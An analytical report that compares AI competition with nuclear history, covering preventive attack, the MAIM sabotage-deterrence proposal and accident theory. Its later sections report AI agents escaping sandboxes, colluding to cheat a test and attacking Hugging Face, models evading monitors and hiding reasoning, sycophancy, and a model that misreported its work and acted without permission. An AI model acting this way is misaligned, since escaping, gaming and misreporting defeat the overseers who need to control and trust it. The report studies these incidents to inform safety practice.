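*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest 2026) applies the commitment problem to AI, examining how the United States could convince a rival that it would not use a decisive lead to threaten the rival's survival. A public promise works by attaching a penalty to breaking it, but the penalty has to outweigh what an aggressive government would gain, and the gain from dominating the world could be enormous. The rival also has to worry that the government's intentions will change, because new leaders take office and the prospect of so much power may change the current ones.

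Still, they think reassurance could work if the rival is already unsure whether AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, whether the United States is on course to get it, and whether Washington would use it for conquest. If the rival puts each of these at 50%, the combined chance is 12.5%, just above the 10% threshold for a feared loss of 200. A promise not to use AI for conquest, even if only partly believed, could lower the last of these to 30%. The combined chance would then be 7.5%, and an attack would no longer make sense.

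### Attacks that states considered

The United States was the first country to face this choice with nuclear weapons. From 1945 to 1949 it alone had the bomb, and its leaders knew this would not last. Sagan found that many senior American officers favoured preventive war against the Soviet Union in those years and into the 1950s. In 1950 the Air Force suspended Orvil Anderson, the head of its Air War College, after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week if ordered to. In 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff suggested that the country consider provoking a war before the Soviet hydrogen bomb became a serious threat. President Eisenhower had wondered about the idea the year before but rejected it, and his administration's formal policy ruled out preventive war.

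According to Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, John F. Kennedy seriously considered using force in the early 1960s to stop China from getting the bomb. The options included tactical nuclear weapons and Taiwanese saboteurs. American officials decided that the military toll would be too high, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. In hindsight, Kennedy seems to have overestimated the danger of a nuclear-armed China, since China did not use its nuclear weapons to attack anyone.

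Other governments came close to preventive attacks. India's prime minister Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta but called it off at the last minute. Egypt planned to destroy Israel's Dimona reactor in 1967. In 1994 the United States was prepared to risk a war to stop North Korea's programme, but the two countries struck a deal. The Soviet Union seriously considered bombing Chinese nuclear sites in 1969, when China already had the bomb. That case counts against Waltz's claim that preventive strikes on a state that has or may have nuclear weapons are "hard to imagine", although nobody has carried out such an attack against a nuclear-armed great power.

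### Attacks that states carried out

Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks on the nuclear sites of non-nuclear states since 1941, most of them during wars that had begun for other reasons. In the Second World War, British commandos, Allied bombers and saboteurs attacked a Norwegian plant that made heavy water for Germany's atomic research. Hundreds of bombs dropped in November 1943 set production back only a few months. Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s.

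Israel's air attack on the Iraqi reactor Osirak in June 1981 is the most famous peacetime case. It destroyed the reactor and killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. France had supplied Osirak for peaceful use, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, had it under safeguards. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, believed that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have built several bombs and destroyed Israel. A leader who fears that his country will be destroyed needs little certainty before he attacks. Scholars still disagree about how much the raid achieved. Iraq continued its nuclear work, and when the United States bombed it in 1991, some sites escaped damage partly because the Americans did not know about them.

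In September 2007 Israel bombed a reactor at al Kibar in Syria, which the Syrians were building with North Korean help and had not yet switched on. Israel had first asked President George W. Bush to do it. He thought the raid would be militarily easy but refused because bombing a country without warning would cause a political backlash. Few leaders criticised Israel afterwards, and Syria bulldozed what was left of the site.

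Iraq and Syria each had one essential facility, and neither was close to a bomb. Fuhrmann warned that Iran would be a harder target, because an attacker would probably have to destroy about six sites. Years later, in June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran for twelve days. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), they destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's enrichment plants except one at Isfahan, which Iran had declared to the IAEA but never let it inspect.

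More than a year later, inspectors had still not returned to any of the bombed sites. The agency did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026). International Business Times' *UN Nuclear Watchdog Cannot Verify Iran's Underground Nuclear Plant* (2026) reported that the agency also could not account for a stockpile of 441 kg of enriched uranium. Iran told the agency in November 2026 that it could not discuss monitoring while under threat of attack, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed while it is under threat* (2026).

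The bombing reduced what Iran could do but made its remaining capability much harder to estimate. Outsiders now know less about p in the inequality than before, so any later decision about whether to attack is more likely to be a mistake.

### When states attack, and whether it works

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) covers every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. States were more likely to attack or consider attacking if they had fought the target before, if the target was highly autocratic, or if the two had conflicting foreign policies. The prospect of military retaliation did not deter attackers, and fear of international condemnation seemed to make no difference.

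The last finding fits poorly with some of the cases. Indian officials worried about condemnation before they dropped the Kahuta plan, and Bush gave a similar reason for refusing to bomb Syria. Such worries may stop particular attacks without showing up as a pattern in a small set of cases. The result about retaliation is also weak evidence about the United States and China, because every target in the data lacked nuclear weapons, and an attacker willing to risk a conventional reprisal might not risk a nuclear one.

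*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) examines whether attacks on nuclear programmes delay them, using 16 attacks from 1942 to 2007. Peacetime attacks caused modest delays. Wartime attacks were less effective because they often missed or the attacker did not know where the important sites were. The successful attacks came long before the target was near a bomb, which is also when an attack is hardest to justify under international law. By the same logic, an attacker would do best to hit a rival's AI programme early, before there was much evidence of danger.

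Waltz had drawn a gloomier conclusion in 1981. A state can strike most safely while its rival's programme is young, but the rival can then start again, so the attacker has to be ready to repeat the strike or occupy the country. He thought the Osirak raid had made Arab states more determined to get the bomb and more secretive about it. Once a programme is advanced, the attacker can't be sure the target has no weapons to retaliate with. Waltz expected most governments to see this and hold back. In 2012 he argued that an Iranian bomb would make the Middle East more stable.

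Sagan doubted that military organisations would make this calculation soberly. He gave five reasons why officers favour preventive war more than civilians do. People who expect war are more likely to join the military, and training then strengthens their belief that war is coming sooner or later. Officers learn to think of victory as defeating the enemy, so they give less weight to diplomatic and moral considerations. They prefer offensive plans, which let them fight on their own terms. They plan one step at a time, so they neglect what comes after the war. They also see managing the post-war world as the politicians' job.

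Sagan's theory fits the American debates of the 1950s well but explains later cases less well. Kennedy, Indira Gandhi and Begin, who considered or ordered preventive attacks, were all civilians, so civilian control is a weaker safeguard than Sagan hoped. The record since 1981 supports Waltz on Iraq and so far on Iran, where attacks led to secrecy and more fighting, but not on Syria, where one raid seems to have ended the programme.

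The attacker in these scenarios is a government, so the military officers who matter are those advising the state that is falling behind. AI companies employ few officers, but that does little to reduce the risk.

### Sabotage as deterrence

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which is meant to turn the danger of preventive attack into a source of stability. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

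The bid for dominance that rivals would sabotage is mainly an attempt to be the first to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. They think this attempt would threaten rivals because the leading state could use the system to dominate them, or could lose control of it, which might endanger everyone. A rival therefore has a motive to intervene even if it fully trusts the leader's intentions.

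The proposed response escalates in steps. States would begin by spying on the project to learn what to target. Then they would sabotage it covertly, for example by recruiting an insider to tamper with the model or by hacking the training process so that the finished system performed badly. If that failed, they could openly launch cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling or power supply. The final steps are missile strikes on data centres and then threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the lower steps to be enough.

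They believe the threat would deter because data centres are much easier to disrupt than to protect, and a government that expects its rivals to ruin the project has little reason to start it. Debs and Monteiro described the same situation, in which nobody dares to begin a programme that everyone can see. Both arguments depend on rivals being able to see the programme.

Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, while MAIM, as AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* points out, relies on preventing the act. If the sabotage comes too late, the threat has failed for good. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a related point with a formula. In a nuclear standoff, a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is larger than

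V* = (I + (1 − π) × D) ÷ π

where I is the cost of preparing the strike, D is the damage from retaliation and π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy. If I is 10 and D is 1,000, a strike that is 90% sure to disarm the enemy needs a prize of about 122. With only a 10% chance, the prize would have to be 9,100, which is why a secure second-strike capability keeps the peace. The paper argues that nothing comparable restrains a state racing to build AI, because the winner would dominate the loser completely and the loser would have no second strike.

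That conclusion assumes AI would make the loser's nuclear missiles useless. Fearon disputed this in an essay for Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection that RAND commissioned with the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. He thinks even very capable AI could not reliably disarm a well-prepared nuclear state or build a perfect missile defence. The defender can use decoys, move its weapons at random and find other ways to deliver them, and the attacker can't test its plan under real conditions. If Fearon is right, losing the AI race would be bad but not fatal, and L would be much too small to justify a war between nuclear powers.

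But a government acts on what it believes L to be. In the same collection, Karl Mueller argues that fear of a disarming strike could provoke an attack even if such a strike were impossible. Warning governments about AI could therefore make an attack more likely. In its account of a RAND study of preventive attack, the newsletter Import AI says that leaders who understand how powerful AI could become may be better prepared for it, but also have more reason to attack a rival who is about to get it.

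### Objections to MAIM

Rivals may be unable to see what they are supposed to prevent. Sarah Kreps notes in her essay for the collection that progress in AI is hidden in data, private code and computing clusters. A satellite can find a data centre and perhaps estimate its power use, but it can't show whether the machines inside are training a superintelligence or answering customers' questions. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on espionage to find this out. They also suggest inspections, which AI systems might carry out so that the inspecting side learns no other secrets. Espionage may well work against companies not built to resist foreign intelligence services, though a state that discovers a leak will try to close it.

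It is also unclear which advance should trigger an attack. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects superintelligence to emerge through a thousand small steps, with large gains in some fields and small ones in others. No single step would justify a war, so a state could take them one after another until its rival had lost the chance to respond. The MAIM proposal calls for rivals to tell each other in advance how they would escalate. That would reduce the risk that a government mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war, but it doesn't settle when the first attack should come. A treaty could be more definite. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, explicitly names force against a banned project as a last resort after diplomacy has failed. The draft argues that saying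 this openly strengthens deterrence and allows the treaty to limit when a state may act.

Mazarr's more practical objection is that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, so the threat to do so isn't believable. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that hiding or burying large data centres is slow and very expensive, and that an attacker doesn't need to destroy them all to disrupt a training run. A model that needs one enormous site is easy to disrupt, but their reply is much weaker if developers can spread the work over many smaller sites or make progress with much less computing power.

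Of the objections to MAIM, escalation would have the worst consequences. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) was an early critique of MAIM. Looking back on it, Mazarr says each side would watch the other with almost paranoid intensity and might easily misread what it saw. He adds that MAIM reverses Cold War deterrence, because it would require both sides to stay ready to strike first. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill few people, and improving cyber weapons, so that states would have alternatives to missiles. These measures would make each attack less destructive, but they would also reduce the drawbacks of attacking (C), so a government would need less certainty before it acted.

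The defenders reply more broadly that preventive sabotage will happen anyway. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that any superpower would act to stop a rival from turning its lead in AI into permanent superiority, and that stabilising measures could direct this impulse towards deterrence. Patell and Guest quote them as holding that states cannot trust rivals not to use superintelligence against them. This fairly describes the commitment problem, but it assumes the trailing state is nearly certain that the threat is real. If that state has doubts, as it probably will, partial reassurance may be enough to prevent an attack.

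*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) gives some support to the pessimists. In its simplest model of the American-Chinese competition, cooperation brings both countries the most growth, but sabotage is each country's better choice whatever the other does. Adding the possibility of pre-emptive strikes makes the competition less stable. Cooperation becomes possible only when the model includes dangers the two countries share, such as misuse and loss of control. The result depends on the payoffs Root chose, so it is better evidence that mutual sabotage is a coherent outcome than that it is likely.

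### How likely an attack is

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give several reasons to doubt that a state would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme. The two leading countries also both have nuclear weapons, so it is hard to imagine either going to war over activity that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba, and they think an attack would be much more likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. An AI race would also make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous, because the island makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

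In the RAND collection, Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether faster progress makes this danger greater. Kreps thinks the worst time is the long, uncertain period before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason and plan across many fields, because rivals can easily misjudge each other then. She would therefore prefer to get through it quickly, with enough openness for governments to follow each other's progress. Brundage thinks the speed itself is dangerous, because competitors will neglect safety and governments will have less time to handle a crisis. In terms of the inequality, Kreps is concerned with mistakes about p, while rapid progress of the kind Brundage describes could make L very large within a short time. Kreps's proposal works only if competitors are fairly open while they race, and a state that expects an attack has good reason to be secretive.

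Neither government seems close to the threshold. Mazarr writes that most reports on Chinese thinking describe a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the guiding aim it is in Silicon Valley. Yet the report also recommends that the US government hold an exercise on when and how it might stop China from developing AGI. It says Washington should consider striking China's data centres if a surprise breakthrough brought China close to it. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026) notes that many criticised the proposal as reckless.

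An American lead does not rule out a preventive attack, because Washington might attack if it believed it was about to lose that lead. Most writing on the subject assumes that China would be the one tempted to attack. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, during its conflict with the United States. It was not trying to prevent superintelligence, but the attacks show that large data centres are hard to protect from a determined enemy, even one much weaker than China.

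Several researchers have looked for ways to make attacks pointless without threatening anyone. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient. Mazarr also favours resilience, and wants the United States and China to formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. He would hide and disperse the important facilities, defend the rest, and make sure the country could still retaliate after an attack.

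Resilience lowers s, the chance that an attack succeeds, and so makes war less attractive. But it also removes the main restraint in MAIM, because rivals cannot deter a project they cannot stop. A state that wanted to dominate the others would then be free to try. Resilience is therefore stabilising only if an attack by a frightened rival is a greater danger than an unchecked bid for dominance by the leader.

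### One project or several

Hendrycks and colleagues oppose a single American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence partly because it would invite attack. The project would need an enormous, conspicuous site, and China would see it as evidence that Washington was seeking a decisive advantage. A rival would find it more alarming than several commercial developers and easier to sabotage.

The number of targets could greatly affect whether a rival attacks. Suppose a rival expects to lose 50 if the United States pulls ahead and 20 in a conflict, and has an 80% chance of stopping any one project. Against a single project, s × L is 0.8 × 50 = 40, so the rival should attack if it is more than 50% sure of the danger. If five American companies are equally close to building the decisive system, the rival has to stop all five. If its chances against each are independent, it succeeds only 0.8⁵ =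 33% of the time. Then s × L is about 16, which is less than the 20 it would lose in a conflict, so it should not attack even if it is certain of the danger. This protection disappears if all five companies depend on the same power grid, chip supplier or cloud provider, since one attack could then stop them all.

Dividing AI development among several companies in one country does little to reduce the shift in power between countries, because a foreign rival may lose as much to any one of them as to a national project. Patell and Guest note that Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system, as evidence of American state power even though a private company had built it. A merger of the leading American companies might still alarm Chinese leaders, because it would suggest that the US government had taken charge and meant to use what the companies built.

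A close competitor in another country reduces the shift in power that a breakthrough would cause. If China is three months behind and can expect to catch up, it loses less from an American breakthrough than if it is three years behind, so it has less reason to start a war. The benefit would be smaller if AI research sped up so much that a lead of a few months became decisive.

With more than two states near the frontier, an attacker also has to consider the others. Dale Copeland argued in *The Origins of Major War* (2000) that a declining great power is readier to attack when it has only one serious rival. If it has several, a costly war against one leaves it weaker than the rest, even if it wins. By this reasoning, a third and fourth country with strong AI would make preventive war between the first two less attractive. Waltz, by contrast, thought war was less likely with two great powers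 than with several.

But more developers also make it harder to tell which one poses a threat. A government can concentrate its spies on one national project and estimate its progress reasonably well. With ten companies in four countries, a breakthrough could come from any of them, and the government is more likely to miss the danger or attack the wrong target. Kreps warns that companies follow their own incentives and timetables, which makes it harder for governments to signal their intentions and could lead to escalation that no government planned. More suspects also make sabotage of a training run harder to trace and therefore harder to deter.

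Moving from several developers to one may be more dangerous than either arrangement. A rival that has tolerated five competing companies for years would see them merge, guard their sites and stop publishing results within a few months. It would reasonably conclude that L was about to rise, that s would soon fall as the new project's defences improved, and that any attack should therefore come before the merger was complete.

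## Why organisations have accidents with dangerous technology

Besides the risk of preventive war, a nuclear weapon or an AI system could cause a catastrophe by accident. Whether arsenals meet Sagan's requirement of being safe from accidental and unauthorised use depends on the organisations that keep them. Scholars who study accidents disagree about how safe an organisation can become. If good management can make serious failures extremely rare, one more careful AI developer adds little danger, but if such failures are bound to happen eventually, every developer adds to the danger, however conscientious its staff.

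### Normal accidents and high reliability

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators thought the valve had closed because a light on the control panel had gone out, but this showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Other instruments suggested there was too much water in the reactor, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. Each fault was small, but together they caused the damage.

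In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow argued that accidents will happen sooner or later in any system that is both interactively complex and tightly coupled. Interactive complexity means that the parts affect one another in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot easily understand. Tight coupling means that steps follow one another quickly and in a fixed order, so a fault spreads before anyone can work out what is wrong. He called these accidents "normal", even though they may be rare, because they come from the system's design and no organisation can foresee every way its system might fail.

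Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, developed high-reliability theory by studying organisations that had far fewer accidents than expected. One example is the American aircraft carrier, where jets land about a minute apart and even the most junior sailor can stop a landing. In *More Will Be Worse*, Sagan reduces the theory's advice to three strategies: having several backups for anything important, correcting procedures after each mistake, and using training and discipline to make safety a habit.

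Disasters happen too rarely for us to test the theories by counting them, but the theories also make different predictions about near misses. High-reliability theory predicts that a well-run organisation will have few near misses, that its backups will stop them from becoming disasters, and that it will fix the cause. Perrow's theory predicts that unusual combinations of faults will produce many near misses, and that the backups themselves will cause some of them.

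### Sagan's test

Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), again using the United States as his hard case. Its forces had never had an accidental nuclear explosion, so he searched declassified records to see how close they had come, especially during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962.

Around midnight on 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder. He shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm, which also triggered alarms at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, someone had wired the alarm wrongly, and it sounded the order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots knew there would be no drills during the crisis, so they assumed that war had begun. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his headlights.

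The bad wiring had done no harm until then. The ban on drills was a sensible precaution, but it took away the pilots' best reason to doubt the alarm.

Three days later, operators at a radar station in New Jersey told the air defence command that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. Someone had loaded a test tape that simulated such an attack, and a satellite happened to come over the horizon while the tape was running. Other radars that could have checked the report were not operating. The command learned that the alarm was false only when no explosion occurred in Tampa.

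During the Cuban missile crisis, officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana rigged their new Minuteman missiles so that they could launch them immediately on their own, a serious breach of the safety rules. Sagan found that when investigators arrived after the crisis, someone altered the evidence to hide the breach from senior commanders. At Vandenberg in California, the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and long-range missiles, secretly put nuclear warheads on nine of its ten test missiles. It then launched the tenth over the Pacific because a test was scheduled. Nobody seems to have considered how the Soviet Union would interpret a launch from a base that had just gone on nuclear alert.

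The relevant procedures did not change after the incidents at Malmstrom and Vandenberg and the false alarm over Tampa, and the forces repeated many of the same risky operations during the October 1973 alert. Sagan concluded that the evidence fitted Perrow's theory much better than its rival.

A defender of high reliability theory can read the same incidents as successes, since an officer stopped the fighters and the air defence command did not start a war over the false alarm about Tampa. La Porte and Rochlin also objected that they had never claimed any organisation could avoid all failures. Perrow's theory has a similar weakness, because no accident-free record can refute a prediction that an accident will happen eventually. The better test is whether an organisation fixes the cause of a near-accident. The American record on this was poor, which is the strongest part of Sagan's case.

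### When a safeguard causes the accident

SAC worried that a Soviet attack might begin by destroying the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland. If the radar went silent, SAC's officers would not know whether the cause was a failed cable or an attack. The air defence command therefore installed sensors at Thule that would report a nuclear explosion. SAC also wanted its own source of information, so it kept a B-52 bomber circling above the base to check that the radar was still there. The bomber carried hydrogen bombs because it belonged to a force that flew ready for war.

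Sagan points out that nobody had planned for the bomber to crash. If it had fallen on the base at Thule and one of its bombs had exploded, the radar would have gone dead, the sensors would have reported a nuclear blast and the crew would not have answered. SAC would have had three apparent confirmations of a Soviet attack, all from one accident. On 21 January 1968, a B-52 on this mission caught fire and crashed on the sea ice about seven miles from the base. The conventional explosives in its bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion. SAC still planned to fly armed bombers over Thule in future crises.

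A backup adds much less safety if it can fail for the same reason as the original, as a second AI system trained in the same way as the first might. If two safeguards each fail once in 100 emergencies, and their failures are independent, both fail once in 10,000. If a single cause, such as a fire or the failure of a shared power supply, also disables both once in 1,000 emergencies, the chance that both fail rises to about 1 in 900. Adding a third such safeguard that the same cause can disable reduces the chance that all three fail only to about 1 in 1,000, and it makes the system harder to understand.

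Organisations add such safeguards anyway, partly because they have to be seen to act after an accident. Sagan also blames rivalry between units. The unit that runs a new layer of protection gains staff and independence, and Strategic Air Command was glad to have a source of warning under its own control.

### Why near misses stay hidden

An organisation can learn from mistakes only if its members admit them. After an accident, senior managers have a strong incentive to blame the operators, because this clears the managers of responsibility and costs less than changing the equipment. The operators know this, so they report as little as they can. A strong safety culture does not necessarily help. Sagan thought intense loyalty and discipline could make members protect the organisation's reputation and ignore outside criticism, which is roughly the problem investigators met at Malmstrom.

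Events since Sagan wrote fit the pattern of blame. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile that landed more than 100 km inside Pakistan. The government at first attributed the launch to a technical malfunction, but later dismissed three air force officers for departing from procedure.

### New nuclear states and Waltz's reply

Sagan expected new nuclear states to have more accidents than the United States. Poor states build cruder weapons. One UN inspector thought a rifle bullet could set off the bomb Iraq had designed before 1991. States that build in secret cannot hold full tests, and fewer people check their work. Neighbours such as India and Pakistan have only minutes to decide whether a warning is real, while the superpowers had hours in the early Cold War.

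A leader who fears dying in a surprise attack may also let junior commanders decide for themselves when to fire. In the 1991 Gulf War, Saddam Hussein told officers to launch chemical and biological weapons at Israel if they believed a nuclear bomb had hit Baghdad. That January, American aircraft blew up an ammunition store near Basra with such force that Soviet and Israeli officials contacted Washington to ask whether the bomb had been nuclear. Political turmoil adds to the danger. In 1966, during the Cultural Revolution, the head of China's weapons programme fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead 800 km across the country, partly to win the programme favour with the radicals.

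Waltz replied that every nuclear state had begun with crude forces and had controlled them. He argued that new nuclear states had the same incentive to be careful, and that their small arsenals would be easier to guard than the thousands of warheads that worried Sagan. Sagan partly agreed, but thought the safety problems would lie dormant only while new nuclear states kept their weapons unassembled, and would appear quickly once they deployed them ready to fire.

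The record also supports Waltz, because no nuclear weapon has ever produced a nuclear explosion by accident. This makes a high risk unlikely, but it is compatible with a risk that most people would find alarming. If the chance of such an explosion somewhere in the world were 4% a year, the chance of 81 years without one would be about 1 in 27. At 1% a year, it would be about 44%. In *Kenneth Waltz* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009), the arms control scholar Michael Krepon calls the debate an unfair fight because Sagan needs to be right only once.

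Waltz's point about small arsenals does not carry over to AI. A small arsenal is simple because it has few parts, but a small developer can run thousands of copies of one capable model, and the interactions among those copies are as hard to follow as they would be in a large company.

### Accidents at AI developers

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had placed each agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and set it a cybersecurity test. According to *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026), outside investigators found that around 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes worked together through a message board to cheat on the test. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face to get the answers.

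OpenAI had missed several warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, another team found related activity after an automatic alert. On 5 July the message board broke down, which set off a security investigation. The attack came on 11 July, and OpenAI needed another week to understand it.

Much of this fits Perrow's account of accidents. One shared channel connected what the 1,200 sandboxes were supposed to keep apart, so they did not work as 1,200 separate barriers. Different people saw the warning signs at different times, and apparently nobody put them together until after the attack.

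Perrow's theory covers parts that fail passively, such as a stuck valve, but not a part that looks for gaps in the safeguards. AI executives told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that models often get past their guardrails with techniques that may never have occurred to a person. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes layers of protection, with sandboxes during research and close monitoring when staff use a model. Such layers are worth having, but they will fail together more often than they would by chance if an agent keeps trying until it gets through.

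Mills reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of incidents in which models had misbehaved, for example by escaping a sandbox or trying to avoid a monitor. This number is not comparable with Sagan's near misses, because companies provoke some of the misbehaviour on purpose, many of the attempts failed, and most incidents are not known to have harmed anyone. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, tried to escape in 1.5% of runs of a test that it could not pass any other way. In other incidents, though, OpenAI's agents put 53 images from ChatGPT users online and breached an Australian government website.

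The monitors can fail too. Developers read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, partly to catch bad intentions. If training rewards or penalises that reasoning, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks good. OpenAI found that it had accidentally graded reasoning in this way. *A review of Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* calls on AI companies to develop practices that reliably catch such errors before they affect several frontier models. Like the common cause in the safeguards example, such an error can weaken the same check on every model that went through the faulty training.

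Ordinary management failures have also caused trouble. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users and encouraged bad ideas. Some expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but it scored well on the company's measurements and early users liked it, so OpenAI went ahead. It began withdrawing the update three days later. The next month Elon Musk's company xAI said that someone had evaded its review process and changed the instructions of its chatbot Grok, which then brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Better management could probably have prevented both failures, which supports high-reliability theory. Security researchers told Mills that simple fixes would also have prevented part of what made the Hugging Face attack look so dangerous.

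AI development has more slack than a nuclear reactor in some respects. A reactor core keeps producing heat after operators shut it down, whereas OpenAI was able to stop training its Astra model for two weeks that summer, according to the blog thezvi. A company can also withdraw a model that runs on its own computers. But agents act much faster than people can read their logs, and nobody can recall published weights. Training is therefore fairly loosely coupled by Perrow's measure, while running large numbers of agents is tightly coupled.

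### Release dates and GPT-6.1 Astra

Testing takes time that a release schedule may not allow. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, down from months. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only two months into testing.

More rigorous methods, such as safety cases, take longer still. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured and defensible argument that a system is safe enough to deploy in a given setting. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes Anthropic's pilot for Claude Opus 4, which examined nine ways the model might contribute to a catastrophe. The pilot took six months and drew on information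 from hundreds of people. Anthropic had released Opus 4 in May 2025 and had already released newer models by the time it finished the pilot.

Against this background, OpenAI's decision to drop a finished model was unusual. The company had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but cancelled on 28 September because the model had done worse than its predecessor in two respects (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). It was less honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also continued with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. Yet it was better than earlier models at finishing hard tasks without help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told reporters that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

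High-reliability theory would predict something like this. Researchers found a problem in testing, managers listened, and the company gave up a product it had been about to sell. But this is a single case, and ignoring the researchers would have been unusually damaging at the time. OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models the week before, after disclosing that its agents had entered government websites without authorisation, and AI executives were due at the White House the next day. The delay was also short, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November.

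A check before release also comes too late for some accidents. About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face incident ran on a model that OpenAI had never released. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* put more emphasis on security and monitoring during research. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day the company dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, went further. It holds that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings complexity that makes them hard to do as rigorously as in aviation or nuclear power, an argument similar to Perrow's.

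### What operators and developers must report

American nuclear power stations must report emergencies to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission within an hour and many lesser problems within four or eight hours. They must also send a written report on significant events within 60 days. The rules cover faults that could have stopped a safety system from working, even if the system was never needed. The Commission publishes most of these reports, keeps inspectors at each station and can order a station to shut down.

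Nuclear weapons get less outside scrutiny. The armed forces report accidents up their own chain of command, an arrangement that failed at Malmstrom. In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other immediately about any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion and create a risk of war.

AI companies now have some duties to report safety incidents. According to CIO Dive, OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The California law, as passed in 2025, gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The European code sets deadlines of between two and 15 days for reports to the EU's AI Office, depending on the harm.

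The larger difference is in what counts as an incident. California's definition mostly requires death or injury, or a catastrophe that has already begun. The main exception covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so the duty to report it would probably have depended on that exception, and the company would have been the first to judge whether it applied. Nuclear power station operators have to report many failures that hurt nobody, which lets the industry learn from them before a similar failure does serious harm.

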